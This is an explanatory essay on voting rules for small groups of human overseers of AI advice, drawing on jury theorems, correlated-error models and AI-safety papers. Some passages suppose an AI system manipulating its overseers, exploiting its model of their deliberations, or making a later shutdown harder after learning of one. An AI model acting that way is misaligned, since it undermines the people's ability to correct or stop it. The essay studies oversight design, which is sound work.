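# Requiring Unanimous Agreement from a Small Group of AI Overseers

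## What a unanimity rule for AI overseers would require

A unanimity rule for AI oversight requires every member of a small group to approve an AI system's advice before anyone acts on it. Suppose that five engineers run a payment service, and the AI system that maintains its software recommends replacing the module that screens transactions for fraud. Its explanation is that the old module is slow, the new one passed its tests, and the switch takes an hour. The engineers read this, question the system, discuss the advice and vote. Each engineer is an *overseer*, a person whose approval the company seeks before acting on the advice. Under a *unanimity rule*, the switch needs all five votes. Under a *majority rule*, it needs three. A *quorum rule* sets some fixed number short of all, such as four ("quorum" here means the number who must agree, not the number who must attend). If too few engineers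 vote yes, the company follows a *default*, which here is to keep the old module.

The group can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a bad proposal (a *wrongful approval*), as a jury might convict an innocent defendant, or turn down a good one (a *wrongful refusal*), as a jury might fail to convict a guilty defendant. If the engineers would vote the same way under any rule, requiring more votes makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common. (They may well vote differently under different rules, and much of the research on juries is about this.) So the case for unanimity starts from the judgment that a bad change would do far more damage than a missed good one.

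That judgment depends on the default, because a unanimity rule is cautious only where the default is safe. If the old module is merely slow, the company loses little by keeping it. But if thieves have found a hole in it, each week without agreement costs money, and an engineer who votes no out of caution picks the more dangerous option.

### Informed agreement

The rule also needs a standard for what counts as agreement, since an engineer who approves a change without understanding it adds nothing to the check. European law sets a similar standard for individual overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and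 stop the system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) connects these clauses with a need for epistemic access, causal power and self-control. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) defines epistemic access as knowing enough about the system and understanding the consequences of one's own interventions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, and self-control is roughly the ability to make up one's own mind and act on it.

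For the five engineers, informed agreement would mean that each knows what the new module does, where the AI system's recommendations tend to go wrong, and what will happen if the group refuses. Each must also be able to refuse in practice. A junior engineer whose manager has already announced the switch has a formal vote but little power to affect the outcome.

Meeting this standard takes time, and no group could meet it for everything an AI system does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the general point that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent that works through long chains of steps. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The requirements would be looser for agents that have proved reliable. On this approach, a unanimity rule would cover a short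 list of serious decisions. Someone would have to draw up the list, and a dangerous change that looked routine would never come to a vote.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that people often still disagree about a project's value after they have been thoroughly briefed and had a chance to deliberate together. A four-to-one split among the engineers therefore does not prove that the dissenter has missed something. Well-briefed people can also agree and all be wrong. If the five engineers learned about the new module from the same AI system, and its explanation leaves out a flaw, they may make a *shared error*, a mistake that several members make because they have a common source or influence. When all five votes rest on one explanation, they may provide little more evidence than a single vote would.

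### The direction of the rule

A unanimity rule must specify which action requires everyone's agreement. If all five engineers must agree to switch to the new module, any one of them can veto the switch. But if the module is already running and company policy requires all five to agree before anyone shuts it off, one engineer can keep it running even when it is faulty and the other four want to stop it.

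| Rule | What one member can do alone | What happens if members disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All must agree to act | Prevent the action | No action |
| Any one may act | Take the action | Action |
| All must agree to stop | Keep the system running | System keeps running |
| Any one may stop | Stop the system | System stops |

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that some powerful AI systems overseen by several parties should perhaps be shut down only with the overseers' full consensus, while others should perhaps be shut down on any one overseer's command. They do not say which systems should follow which rule. In an earlier chapter, they suggest letting each member of a diverse committee start a shutdown, as one way to curb the risk-taking habits of any single party. A danger to the public threatens every party on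 the committee, so each added party brings another reason to object. They add that more parties can also make coordination harder and can leave everyone assuming that someone else will deal with a well-known problem.

Bostrom and colleagues modeled how well-meaning people act under rules that let one person decide. Each person estimates the value of a project, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error that is independent of everyone else's. Everyone wants to go ahead exactly when the true value is above zero. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a person will mistake a project of true value −1 for a good one about 16% of the time. If any one of five people can launch the project alone, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%, a problem the paper's title calls the "unilateralist's curse".

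They then observe that a rule under which any one person can spoil a project is formally the same problem with the sign reversed. If all five engineers must approve a change and each votes on a first impression, a change of true value +1, which each has an 84% chance of recognizing as good, fails about 58% of the time, even though nobody in the model is selfish or obstinate. This figure assumes that the five vote without talking to each other, and discussion could raise or lower it.

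Some proposals for AI projects come close to a unanimity rule. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a hypothetical US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff could immediately halt a training run through a designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Pauses of more than an hour would need senior approval, partly because someone might use a false safety concern to sabotage the project. Before moving to the next stage of development, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to an expert board. The board would approve it by supermajority, so one member could not block the move if enough of the others approved.

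Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an older design for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Before starting the AI irrevocably, the programmers could vote on whether to discard it, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. They could not adjust the outcome to their own taste. The paper does not specify how many votes a decision would need. Critch and Krueger give an example closer to requiring unanimity to go ahead, a computer system that runs only after several users have entered their passwords. They offer it as the simplest illustration of shared control and do not recommend it as a rule for a project's team.

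### Juries and overseers

Most of the evidence on unanimity comes from criminal juries. The overseers correspond to the jurors and the proposal to a conviction. The AI system, or an engineer who backs its advice, corresponds roughly to the prosecutor. Each is a *persuader*, meaning anyone, human or AI, who tries to bring the group to one decision. A *holdout* is a juror who still disagrees when most of the others have settled on a verdict, and the term also fits a lone dissenting engineer.

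The parallel fails over *deadlock*, which is what happens when a group does not reach the agreement it needs. Most American criminal juries must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. If eleven jurors want to convict and one does not, the jury hangs, the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecution may try the defendant again before new jurors. The holdout has prevented a conviction without winning an acquittal. An engineer who holds out wins outright, because the old module keeps running just as it would have if all five had voted no. (The victory may not last. If the proposal can come back every week to the same five people, a veto will wear thin.)

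American death-penalty law has two ways of handling a jury that deadlocks over the sentence. In five states, a new jury rehears the sentencing part of the case, a rule called "true unanimity". In most of the other states where juries decide, one juror's opposition means a life sentence, which critics call the "single-juror veto". The engineers have a single-juror veto, so anyone who uses jury studies to predict how often overseers would refuse a proposal should count hung juries together with acquittals.

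The engineers also differ from jurors, who are usually strangers serving for one case. They have worked together for years, one may write another's performance review, and all of them may want the product to ship. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often deterred government employees from using official dissent channels, although most agencies formally prohibit retaliation, and proposes letting dissenters stay anonymous by using a surrogate. Anonymity is hard to arrange in a group of five whose members have just argued the matter face to face.

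Jurors also hear from a defense that calls its own witnesses and cross-examines the prosecution's. The engineers may hear only from the AI system, which both recommends the change and supplies the evidence for it. Jurors deliberate in private, whereas the engineers may well deliberate on a channel that the system can read. Critch and Krueger describe a committee member who suspects that an AI system ought to be shut down but is reluctant to propose it, because the others might reject the idea and the system, on learning of it, might make a later shutdown harder. They also warn that if an AI system models a committee's deliberations to serve it better, the same model could make the committee easier to manipulate.

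Most of these differences make a unanimity rule more likely to work for a jury than for the engineers. If jurors give in to pressure, colleagues who share a boss and a deadline probably do too, and a benefit of unanimity seen in juries may not carry over to them. Expertise is an exception, since the engineers, unlike most jurors, know their subject.

### Two expectations about persuasion

The same rule can support opposite predictions. One is that weak proposals should fail under unanimity. An advocate who needs only three of five votes can ignore the two most skeptical engineers, but one who needs all five has to satisfy whoever asks the hardest question. Somebody will notice a proposal's weakness, and the others cannot outvote her.

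But a unanimity rule puts pressure on the skeptic. Four engineers who agree can outvote a fifth under majority rule, but under unanimity they need her vote, so all their impatience is directed at her. She may give way because they have convinced her, or because she is tired and wants to stay on good terms with them, and the five recorded votes don't show which. If doubters give way often enough, the most confident person prevails, and the company makes much the same wrongful approvals as before with a stronger appearance of agreement. Critch and Krueger see a related danger in services that would help overseers resolve disagreements. A service that pushes too hard for agreement, and not hard enough for truth, could lead an institution into "groupthink", in which the wish to agree displaces critical judgment.

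Which of these predictions is right depends on whether people under pressure still vote according to their private judgment. To find out, a researcher needs to know the final votes, what the members thought before they talked, and whether those who changed their votes had also changed their minds.

Unanimity also affects confident advocates and stubborn opponents of action differently. An advocate of the switch has only one vote of five, so she must persuade every colleague who doubts. An opponent can keep the old module in place without persuading anyone, even if she argues badly or refuses to argue. Once the other four have approved, her vote is *pivotal*, meaning that it changes the group's decision given how the others vote. The charge that unanimity hands the outcome to the most confident participant is therefore true of an opponent by the terms of the rule, provided that she does not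 give in. For an advocate, the charge rests on the psychological claim that the others will give in.

Whether a lone opponent's power to block a decision is a fault depends on how strongly her opposition suggests that the decision is bad. Critch and Krueger draw a comparison with a company's hiring committee, which typically rejects a candidate if one member is strongly enough opposed. They think this makes sense because that member may be reacting to a problem that the whole company would face later. Bostrom and colleagues observe that in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, some vetoes presumably reflect national interests while others may reflect a different estimate of the common good. Counting votes cannot distinguish these motives, since an engineer who votes no because she found a bug has the same effect on the outcome as one who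 votes no because she wrote the old module.

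## The arithmetic of votes when errors are independent and when they are shared

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about groups voting between a right option and a wrong one. He assumed that every member has the same chance, above one half, of voting for the right option, and that members err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's. Under majority rule, the group's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as members join (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties). If each member is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 90% of the time, among five 94%, and among nine 98%.

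The theorem does not hold when the vote must be unanimous. Twelve people who each have an 80% chance of recognizing a good proposal will all approve it only 7% of the time, and that figure falls toward zero as the group grows.

### Approval by at least k of n members

Majority rule and unanimity are both rules under which a group of n members approves a proposal if at least k of them vote yes. For the five engineers deciding whether to replace their fraud-screening module, n is 5 and k can be anything from 1 to 5. Suppose that each engineer approves a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, that they err independently, and that each votes her own judgment under any rule. (The last assumption is doubtful, since an engineer who considers when her vote would change the outcome may vote differently under unanimity.) All five then approve a bad proposal with probability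 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, and a good one with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. For a smaller k, the probability of approval is the sum of the probabilities of each number of yes votes from k to 5.

To compare such rules, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the frequency and the cost of the two errors in a single number:

κ = (share of proposals that are bad × cost of a wrongful approval) ÷ (share that are good × cost of a wrongful refusal)

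| Yes votes needed, out of five | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Best rule when κ is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 99.97% | below 1/64 |
| 2 | 26% | 99.3% | 1/64 to 1/4 |
| 3 (majority) | 5.8% | 94% | 1/4 to 4 |
| 4 | 0.67% | 74% | 4 to 64 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.03% | 33% | above 64 |

The last column comes from the cases where two neighboring rules disagree. Requiring five votes instead of four changes the outcome only when exactly four engineers approve. That happens with 41% of good proposals and 0.64% of bad ones, so a four-to-one vote is 64 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. Refusing those proposals is worthwhile only if κ is above 64.

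If half of all proposals are bad, κ is the harm from a wrongful approval divided by the harm from a wrongful refusal, and unanimity is the best rule when that ratio exceeds 64. If only one proposal in ten is bad, the ratio has to exceed 576. A flaw that let thieves empty customers' accounts might well meet that threshold, but a bug that delayed some payments for an afternoon probably would not.

Unanimity blocks fewer good proposals when the group is smaller. Three engineers who must all agree approve 0.8% of bad proposals and 51% of good ones. But requiring four votes of five does better on both counts, approving 0.67% of bad proposals and 74% of good ones, so unanimity among three makes sense here only if the two extra engineers are expensive or less competent.

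### When the members share their evidence

All of these figures assume that voters' errors are independent, and a secret ballot does not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can lead voters to make the same errors even if none influences another, such as the same witness, the same methods, or the same hot and noisy room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that the common cause was misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

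Among cases with the same common causes, such as the same body of evidence, the remaining differences between voters may be independent. But for some bodies of evidence, such as the testimony of a convincing liar, most people are more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's assumption that each voter does better than a coin toss. According to the encyclopedia, the theorem's two main premises are in tension and are seldom both reasonable at the same time.

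*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) describes a jury in which the truth affects the shared evidence, which affects the votes. Each juror has the same chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, but the evidence itself sometimes points the wrong way. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to match the ideal reading but doesn't make the evidence less misleading, so the majority's chance of being right approaches, and never exceeds, the chance that the evidence is sound.

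The model considerably weakens the case for requiring the engineers to be unanimous. Suppose that each engineer reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time and that the evidence is misleading for one proposal in ten, good or bad. All five then approve about 3.3% of bad proposals, a hundred times the earlier figure. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that a proposal is good. When errors were independent, a unanimous yes was 1,024 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. Now it is about 9 times as likely, and adding engineers cannot raise that ratio above 9. If half of all proposals are bad, a unanimous yes from a thousand engineers would still leave a 10% chance that the proposal is bad. Dietrich and List similarly conclude that a unanimous jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt "beyond reasonable doubt" if that means a 95% probability of guilt.

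This model fits the engineers' situation well when they have only the AI system's explanation to go on. It also suggests that giving them other evidence, such as test results that the AI system did not select, could help without any change to the voting rules.

### A common factor in every vote

Li and Hai's model allows for any degree of dependence, whatever its source. Each member forms a score for the proposal, and approves if the score is below a cutoff. For member i the score is

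Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where W is a random number that all the members share for that proposal and εᵢ is a random number of member i's own. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The quantity ρ (rho) is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between two members' scores, and it can be anything from 0 to just under 1. Li and Hai set the cutoff so that a member's own approval rate stays the same whatever ρ is. In the example, W could stand for how persuasive the explanation happens to be, and ε for one engineer's mood, experience or attention.

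If ρ is 0.5, an engineer still wrongly approves 20% of bad proposals. But once one engineer has done so, the chance that any particular colleague does the same rises from 20% to about 44%. The model then gives these results for the group of five, with the percentage of bad proposals approved before the percentage of good ones:

| Rule | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ close to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 5.8% and 94% | 15% and 85% | 20% and 80% |
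| Four of five | 0.67% and 74% | 7% and 73% | 20% and 80% |
| Unanimity | 0.03% and 33% | 2.4% and 51% | 20% and 80% |

As ρ approaches 1, the members' own random numbers stop mattering, and all five vote the same way on almost every proposal. Every rule then has the error rates of a single engineer, however many votes it requires.

At intermediate correlations, adding members reduces error only down to a limit. In a very large group, the individual parts of the scores cancel out, but the shared part, W, remains. With ρ at 0.5, one engineer is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five 14.7%, and a majority of infinitely many 11.7%. The first four added engineers therefore remove more error than all later ones combined. Li and Hai prove that no way of combining the votes removes all the error if the correlation is above zero for both good and bad proposals.

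Correlation weakens unanimity's protection about 75-fold in this example, yet it makes unanimity the best of the five rules once κ passes about 4.7, rather than 64. This happens because correlation also weakens the evidence from a four-to-one vote, which is now only 4.7 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. A company that could safely overrule one dissenter when errors were independent may now need to let a single dissent block a proposal.

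If κ is too high, even unanimity is not strict enough. With shared errors, a unanimous yes is about 21 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one, so if κ is above 21, the company would lose less by refusing every proposal unread than by holding a vote under any of the five rules. With independent errors, the threshold was 1,024. Shared errors can therefore make unanimity inadequate for the gravest decisions, where the case for it seems strongest.

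### When bad proposals produce more agreement than good ones

So far the correlation has been the same for good and bad proposals, but it could differ. Engineers might hesitate over good proposals for unrelated personal reasons, yet all approve a bad one because the same clever explanation convinced them. Someone trying to persuade the whole group could cause this deliberately.

In an extreme case, votes have no correlation on good proposals and a latent correlation of 0.8 on bad ones. All five engineers approve 33% of good proposals and 7.4% of bad ones, so a unanimous yes is 4.4 times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. Exactly four approve 41% of good proposals and 5.2% of bad ones, so a four-to-one vote is 7.9 times as likely for a good proposal. The split vote is better evidence than the unanimous one because full agreement suggests that something has fooled everybody. Requiring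 unanimity is never the best choice in this case, because whenever κ is high enough for it to beat requiring four of five, refusing everything is better still.

Li and Hai give a similar example with nine members, in which nine yes votes provide weaker evidence than eight. When the correlations are equal, each additional yes vote strengthens the case for a proposal. Whatever the pattern of correlation, treating wrongful approvals as more harmful never makes a laxer rule the best one in the family.

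### Measured correlations

Li and Hai estimated correlations from 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, short computer programs and answers to trivia questions, and the researchers knew which were correct. Among the 20 models with openly available weights, pairs from different model families had average latent correlations of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. These similar averages suggest that the extreme case above is unusual, although some pairs agreed more on bad items than on good ones. Asking one model the same question several times produced almost no independent votes, with a median correlation of 1.00.

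These models gave their verdicts without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let them reason, the correlation on bad items fell for a group of open-weight models, and the drop was clear on three of the four tasks. For eight leading commercial models, it barely changed on the two tasks where Li and Hai could estimate it, going from 0.90 to 0.84 on factual claims and from 0.78 to 0.76 on trivia. Those estimates rest on few pairs, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

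They also tested whether knowing the correlations helps in choosing k. They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, picked a threshold for each committee, and measured the losses on the other half. Majority rule had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing k according to the loss from each type of error, while assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50, and also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from considering the loss from each type of error. But they tried only values of κ from 0.25 to 4, and correlation matters most to the case for unanimity when κ is higher.

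Other researchers have found the same dependence by different methods. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. This is a correlation between the errors themselves, which is lower than the latent correlation. The engineers' latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.29 on Kohli's scale. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ), where n is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation. This gives 2.2 votes for the nine models and would give 2.3 for the five engineers. When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voting would have given 99.99%.

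More capable models are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the high-accuracy frontier models had an average error correlation of 0.56 and made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The best results came from mixing frontier models with open-weight ones.

People also share errors. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people without AI help had a collective accuracy of 82.1%, below the benchmark of 87.4% expected if their errors had been independent. A second group had AI help for the first half of its cases. On the later cases, without that help, its members were more accurate and shared fewer errors, and their collective accuracy was 93.2% against a benchmark of 95.8%. A third group, which had reduced AI help during training, became individually more accurate than the people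 without AI but fell slightly further below its own benchmark. AI advice therefore does not always make people's errors more alike, and its timing seems to matter.

### Choosing the size of the group together with the rule

Unanimity is harder to reach in a large group, so it makes sense to choose n and k together. *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2020) does this for criminal juries. In its model, each juror gets either a strong or a weak impression of the evidence. When the evidence is very strong or very weak, all jurors vote the same way. Otherwise, jurors with a strong impression vote to convict and the rest vote to acquit. The jury needs k votes to reach either verdict.

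In this model, a larger jury that must be unanimous hangs more often, so it returns fewer wrong verdicts but also fewer right ones. Relaxing the voting rule increases both. Guerra and colleagues conclude that either a small unanimous jury or a large non-unanimous one can give accurate verdicts without hanging too often. They also conclude that, for a large jury, relaxing the rule raises the number of accurate verdicts faster than removing jurors does.

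That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Jurors must vote independently and sincerely, and the comparison between relaxing the rule and shrinking the jury applies only when strong and weak impressions are equally likely. The paper also assumes that the chance of a strong impression is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, so the differences between jurors carry no information about guilt and a larger jury has no more insight to pool. The formulas also count only the cases in which exactly the required number of jurors agree, when they should count those in which at least that number agree. For twelve jurors who need seven votes, with impressions equally likely, the formula gives a 19% chance of enough votes to convict instead of the correct 39%. Correcting this doesn't change the direction of the trade-off, but it makes the paper's comparison of how fast accuracy changes less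 reliable.

Parisi and Singh (2025), in *Juries in flux*, developed the model further for juries that must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit. They separate three properties. Decisiveness is the chance of reaching a verdict, correctness is the chance that a verdict is right if the jury reaches one, and accuracy is the chance that the jury reaches a verdict and it is right. If the engineers had to be unanimous in both directions, with the original independent error rates, the three would come apart quickly:

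| Group size | Decisiveness | Correctness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 52% | 98.5% | 51% |
| 5 | 33% | 99.9% | 33% |

Parisi and Singh define correctness as the share of verdicts reached that are right, and that share rises with jury size. They state that larger juries reduce correctness, which seems to contradict the table, but their proof shows that the number of right verdicts lost exceeds the number of wrong verdicts avoided, not that the share falls.

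Their formulas also leave out the shared evidence that Dietrich and List emphasize. All the jurors at a trial see the same evidence, but the formulas average each juror's chance of voting guilty over every strength the evidence might have, then multiply those averages. This treats the jurors as if each had attended a different trial, so it understates how often they would all agree, rightly or wrongly. Larger juries would still reach fewer verdicts if this error were corrected.

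A deadlock among overseers counts as a refusal, so the most relevant jury case is one in which prosecutors never retry a defendant after a hung jury. Parisi and Singh find that a larger unanimous jury in this case protects more of the innocent but convicts fewer of the guilty, and that the total number of right outcomes falls if most defendants are guilty. For the engineers, the total can fall even when only half of the proposals are good. A single engineer decides 80% of these proposals correctly. Under a unanimity rule, three engineers decide 75% correctly and five decide 66%, while five engineers using majority rule decide 94% correctly. These totals give both kinds of error the same weight.

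If the company wants very few wrongful approvals, a large group that tolerates some dissent does better under the independent model than a small unanimous one. Requiring seven votes of nine lets through 0.03% of bad proposals, the same as requiring five of five, but approves 74% of good ones instead of 33%. Correlation removes most of this advantage. With ρ at 0.5, requiring eight votes of nine approves 2.7% of bad proposals and 59% of good ones, against 2.4% and 51% for five of five. Adding four engineers who have read the same explanation would hardly justify their time, and the company would do better to find one who has tested the new module herself.

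## Strategic voting in theory and in the laboratory

The figures for the five engineers assumed that each votes on her own judgment, whatever the rule. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued that rational jurors would not do this under a unanimity rule, even if they all wanted the right verdict. Under unanimity, a vote is pivotal only when everybody else votes to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt can therefore reason that if her vote matters, the others must have seen signs of guilt. Their combined evidence may outweigh hers, so she votes to convict. Game theorists call this *strategic voting*, as opposed to *sincere voting*, in which people vote only on their own evidence.

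### Why sincere voting breaks down

Suppose that half of all proposals are good and that the engineers cannot talk before they vote. Each engineer privately receives a *signal*, a piece of evidence for or against the proposal. The signal is correct with probability p, and errors are independent across engineers. Every engineer wants to approve if the probability that the proposal is good is at least q, the required confidence. If q is 0.5, they consider approving a bad proposal as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one.

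Suppose that p is 0.8, everyone votes sincerely, and one engineer has an unfavorable signal. Her vote is pivotal only if the other four have approved, which means that all four had favorable signals. Each favorable signal multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 4, and each unfavorable one divides them by 4. The odds are therefore 4³, or 64 to 1, and the proposal is 98.5% likely to be good, so she should approve it. But each of her colleagues can reason the same way, and once they do, their approvals no longer show that they had favorable signals.

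The five engineers also cannot all approve everything. The fifth would learn nothing from four automatic approvals, and if her own signal were unfavorable, the proposal would have only a 20% chance of being good, so she should refuse it.

The equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own behavior, lies between these extremes. An engineer with a favorable signal always approves, and one with an unfavorable signal approves with probability s. Each colleague then approves a good proposal with probability p + (1 − p)s and a bad one with probability (1 − p) + ps. An engineer with an unfavorable signal will randomize only if approving and refusing are equally attractive when her vote is pivotal. That requires the odds that the proposal is good to equal q/(1 − q):

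[(1 − p)/p] × [(p + (1 − p)s) / ((1 − p) + ps)]ⁿ⁻¹ = q/(1 − q)

The first factor comes from her own signal and the second from the approvals of the other n − 1 members. Solving for s gives

s = (rp − (1 − p)) / (p − r(1 − p)), where r = [(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)]^(1/(n − 1))

With n = 5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, r is about 0.71 and s about 0.56. Each engineer approves 91% of good proposals and 64% of bad ones, and all five together approve about 63% of good proposals and 11% of bad ones. Under majority rule, an engineer's vote changes the outcome only when the other four split evenly, so she should follow her own signal, and sincere voting is an equilibrium. The majority approves 94% of good proposals and 5.8% of bad ones, which is better than unanimity on both counts.

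Adding members would not make the unanimity rule more accurate. As the group grows, each member becomes more willing to approve against her own evidence. With these values of p and q, the group's wrongful approvals rise toward 16%, while its rightful approvals stay near 63%. Condorcet's theorem still holds under majority rule.

### The confidence that members require

The comparison changes if the engineers are more afraid of wrongful approvals. This table gives the equilibrium for five engineers under unanimity, with p still at 0.8:

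| Confidence required (q) | Chance of approving after an unfavorable signal | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 56% | 11% | 63% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.46% | 41% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.16% | 37% |
| 98.5% to 99.9% | 0% | 0.03% | 33% |

At 90%, unanimity lets through far fewer bad proposals than a majority of sincere voters would. Unanimity is still a poor choice, because requiring four of five votes would let through only slightly more bad proposals (0.67%) and would pass 74% of the good ones.

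In the last row, the engineers vote sincerely again. When half of all proposals are bad, a required confidence of 98.5% means a wrongful approval is 64 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Unanimity was the best rule for five sincere voters above that same ratio. So in this model, the engineers vote against their own evidence only when the rule is stricter than their priorities justify.

This matters when one party chooses the rule and others vote under it. A company might require unanimity because it considers a wrongful approval a hundred times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. If the engineers who vote want to ship the product and consider the two errors equally harmful, strategic voting raises the rate of wrongful approvals from the 0.03% the company expected to 11%. Even majority rule would protect the company better. Any remedy would have to change what the engineers care about or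 what they know when they vote.

### Retrials and straw votes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model omits two features of real juries, which *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds separately. The first is the mistrial, since the model treats a hung jury as an acquittal. If a jury must be unanimous either way, a juror's vote is pivotal both when all the others vote to convict and when all the others vote to acquit.

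On a five-member jury with 80% accurate signals, if a juror has seen evidence of innocence, there is an 8% chance that the other four all vote to convict and a 33% chance that they all vote to acquit. Her vote to convict is about four times as likely to block a correct acquittal as to produce a correct conviction. If the other four vote to convict, her vote to acquit also does less harm than before, because it leads to a new trial rather than the release of a defendant who is probably guilty. Sincere voting can then be an equilibrium, and Coughlan shows that when it is, unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other voting rule.

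This defense does not help the engineers, whose split votes count as refusals. The company could imitate a retrial by requiring unanimity for refusals as well as approvals and sending every split vote to a second panel that had not heard about the first. Few companies have enough qualified engineers to do that often.

Coughlan also adds a straw vote, a non-binding ballot before the real one. If the engineers answer it honestly, each learns how many favorable signals the group holds and doesn't have to infer this from how the others might vote. With q at 0.5, three favorable signals out of five are enough to persuade everyone, so all five approve whenever a majority of the signals is favorable. The unanimous group then has the same error rates as majority rule.

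The straw vote works only if people have reason to answer it honestly. Coughlan found that they do when they all agree on how much evidence is enough. If their standards differ and everyone knows it, not everyone will answer honestly, whatever the voting rule.

### What free discussion can achieve

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allowed not only a straw vote but any exchange of messages before the vote, public or private, in one round or many. They proved that all rules short of unanimity then have the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes, whatever the members know or want, and that unanimity has a smaller set.

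In their example of how rules differ without discussion, four jurors have signals that are 75% accurate. Two jurors would convict if the probability of guilt were at least 40%, and the other two would require 60%. If two votes are enough to convict, there is an equilibrium in which the first three jurors vote on their signals and the fourth, one of the stricter pair, always votes to acquit. The jury then convicts whenever at least two of the first three have evidence of guilt. If conviction takes three votes, the fourth juror would always have to vote to convict to produce the same verdicts. But her vote decides the verdict only when exactly two of the other three have evidence of guilt. If she has evidence of innocence, the probability of guilt is then 50%, below her standard of 60%, so she would vote to acquit.

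Discussion removes this difference. The jurors talk, settle on a verdict and all vote for it. No single juror can change the outcome by voting differently, whether the rule requires two votes or three, so none has a reason to. If the jurors are willing to reveal their evidence under one rule, they will therefore be willing under the other. As *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out, this result depends on everyone voting together even when the rule does not require it. Gerardi and Yariv reply that the result does not depend on jurors voting in ways that could only hurt them, as long as no juror is committed to one verdict regardless of the evidence.

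Under unanimity, a juror who dislikes the agreed verdict can block it alone. The rule therefore excludes only the outcomes that some member would veto, which is what a company wants if it trusts each engineer's judgment. However, the theorem describes what could happen, and a group with many possible equilibria may settle on a bad one. The theorem also does not show whether the engineers would tell one another the truth.

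### When a veto makes it safe to hide doubts

In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) concluded that group members with different standards of proof share less information when each of them has to be convinced, contrary to what people often assume.

Their example has three jurors, but it works equally well with three engineers. A strict engineer wants to approve only if all three signals are favorable, and a lenient engineer wants to approve if at least one is. Each knows her own standard but not the others'. They report their signals in a straw vote and then vote under a unanimity rule. A lenient engineer with an unfavorable signal has to decide whether to report it.

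Her report affects the outcome only if the other two signals are favorable and at least one colleague is strict. In that case, if she honestly reports her unfavorable signal, the strict colleague refuses. If she lies, all three reported signals are favorable and everyone approves. Two favorable signals are enough for her, so she prefers to lie. Lying also carries no risk, because she can veto the change herself if both colleagues turn out to have unfavorable signals and she no longer wants it.

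Under majority rule she loses this safety. Her colleagues may both be lenient and both hold unfavorable signals. Her false report would then persuade them to approve a proposal that she would rather refuse, and she could not stop them, whereas an honest report would protect her from this. A strict engineer who hides a favorable signal runs a similar risk. With signals that are 80% accurate, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium under majority rule if the chance that any given colleague is strict is between about 36% and 64%.

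Austen-Smith and Feddersen then proved a general result: under unanimity, full disclosure is possible in equilibrium only if everyone knows that the members would never disagree about what the evidence justifies. In that case, full disclosure is possible under every other rule too. The theorem applies when some body of evidence would convince everybody and all members agree about which way a given piece of evidence points. Both conditions make disclosure easier, so it does not fail because members misread each other's evidence.

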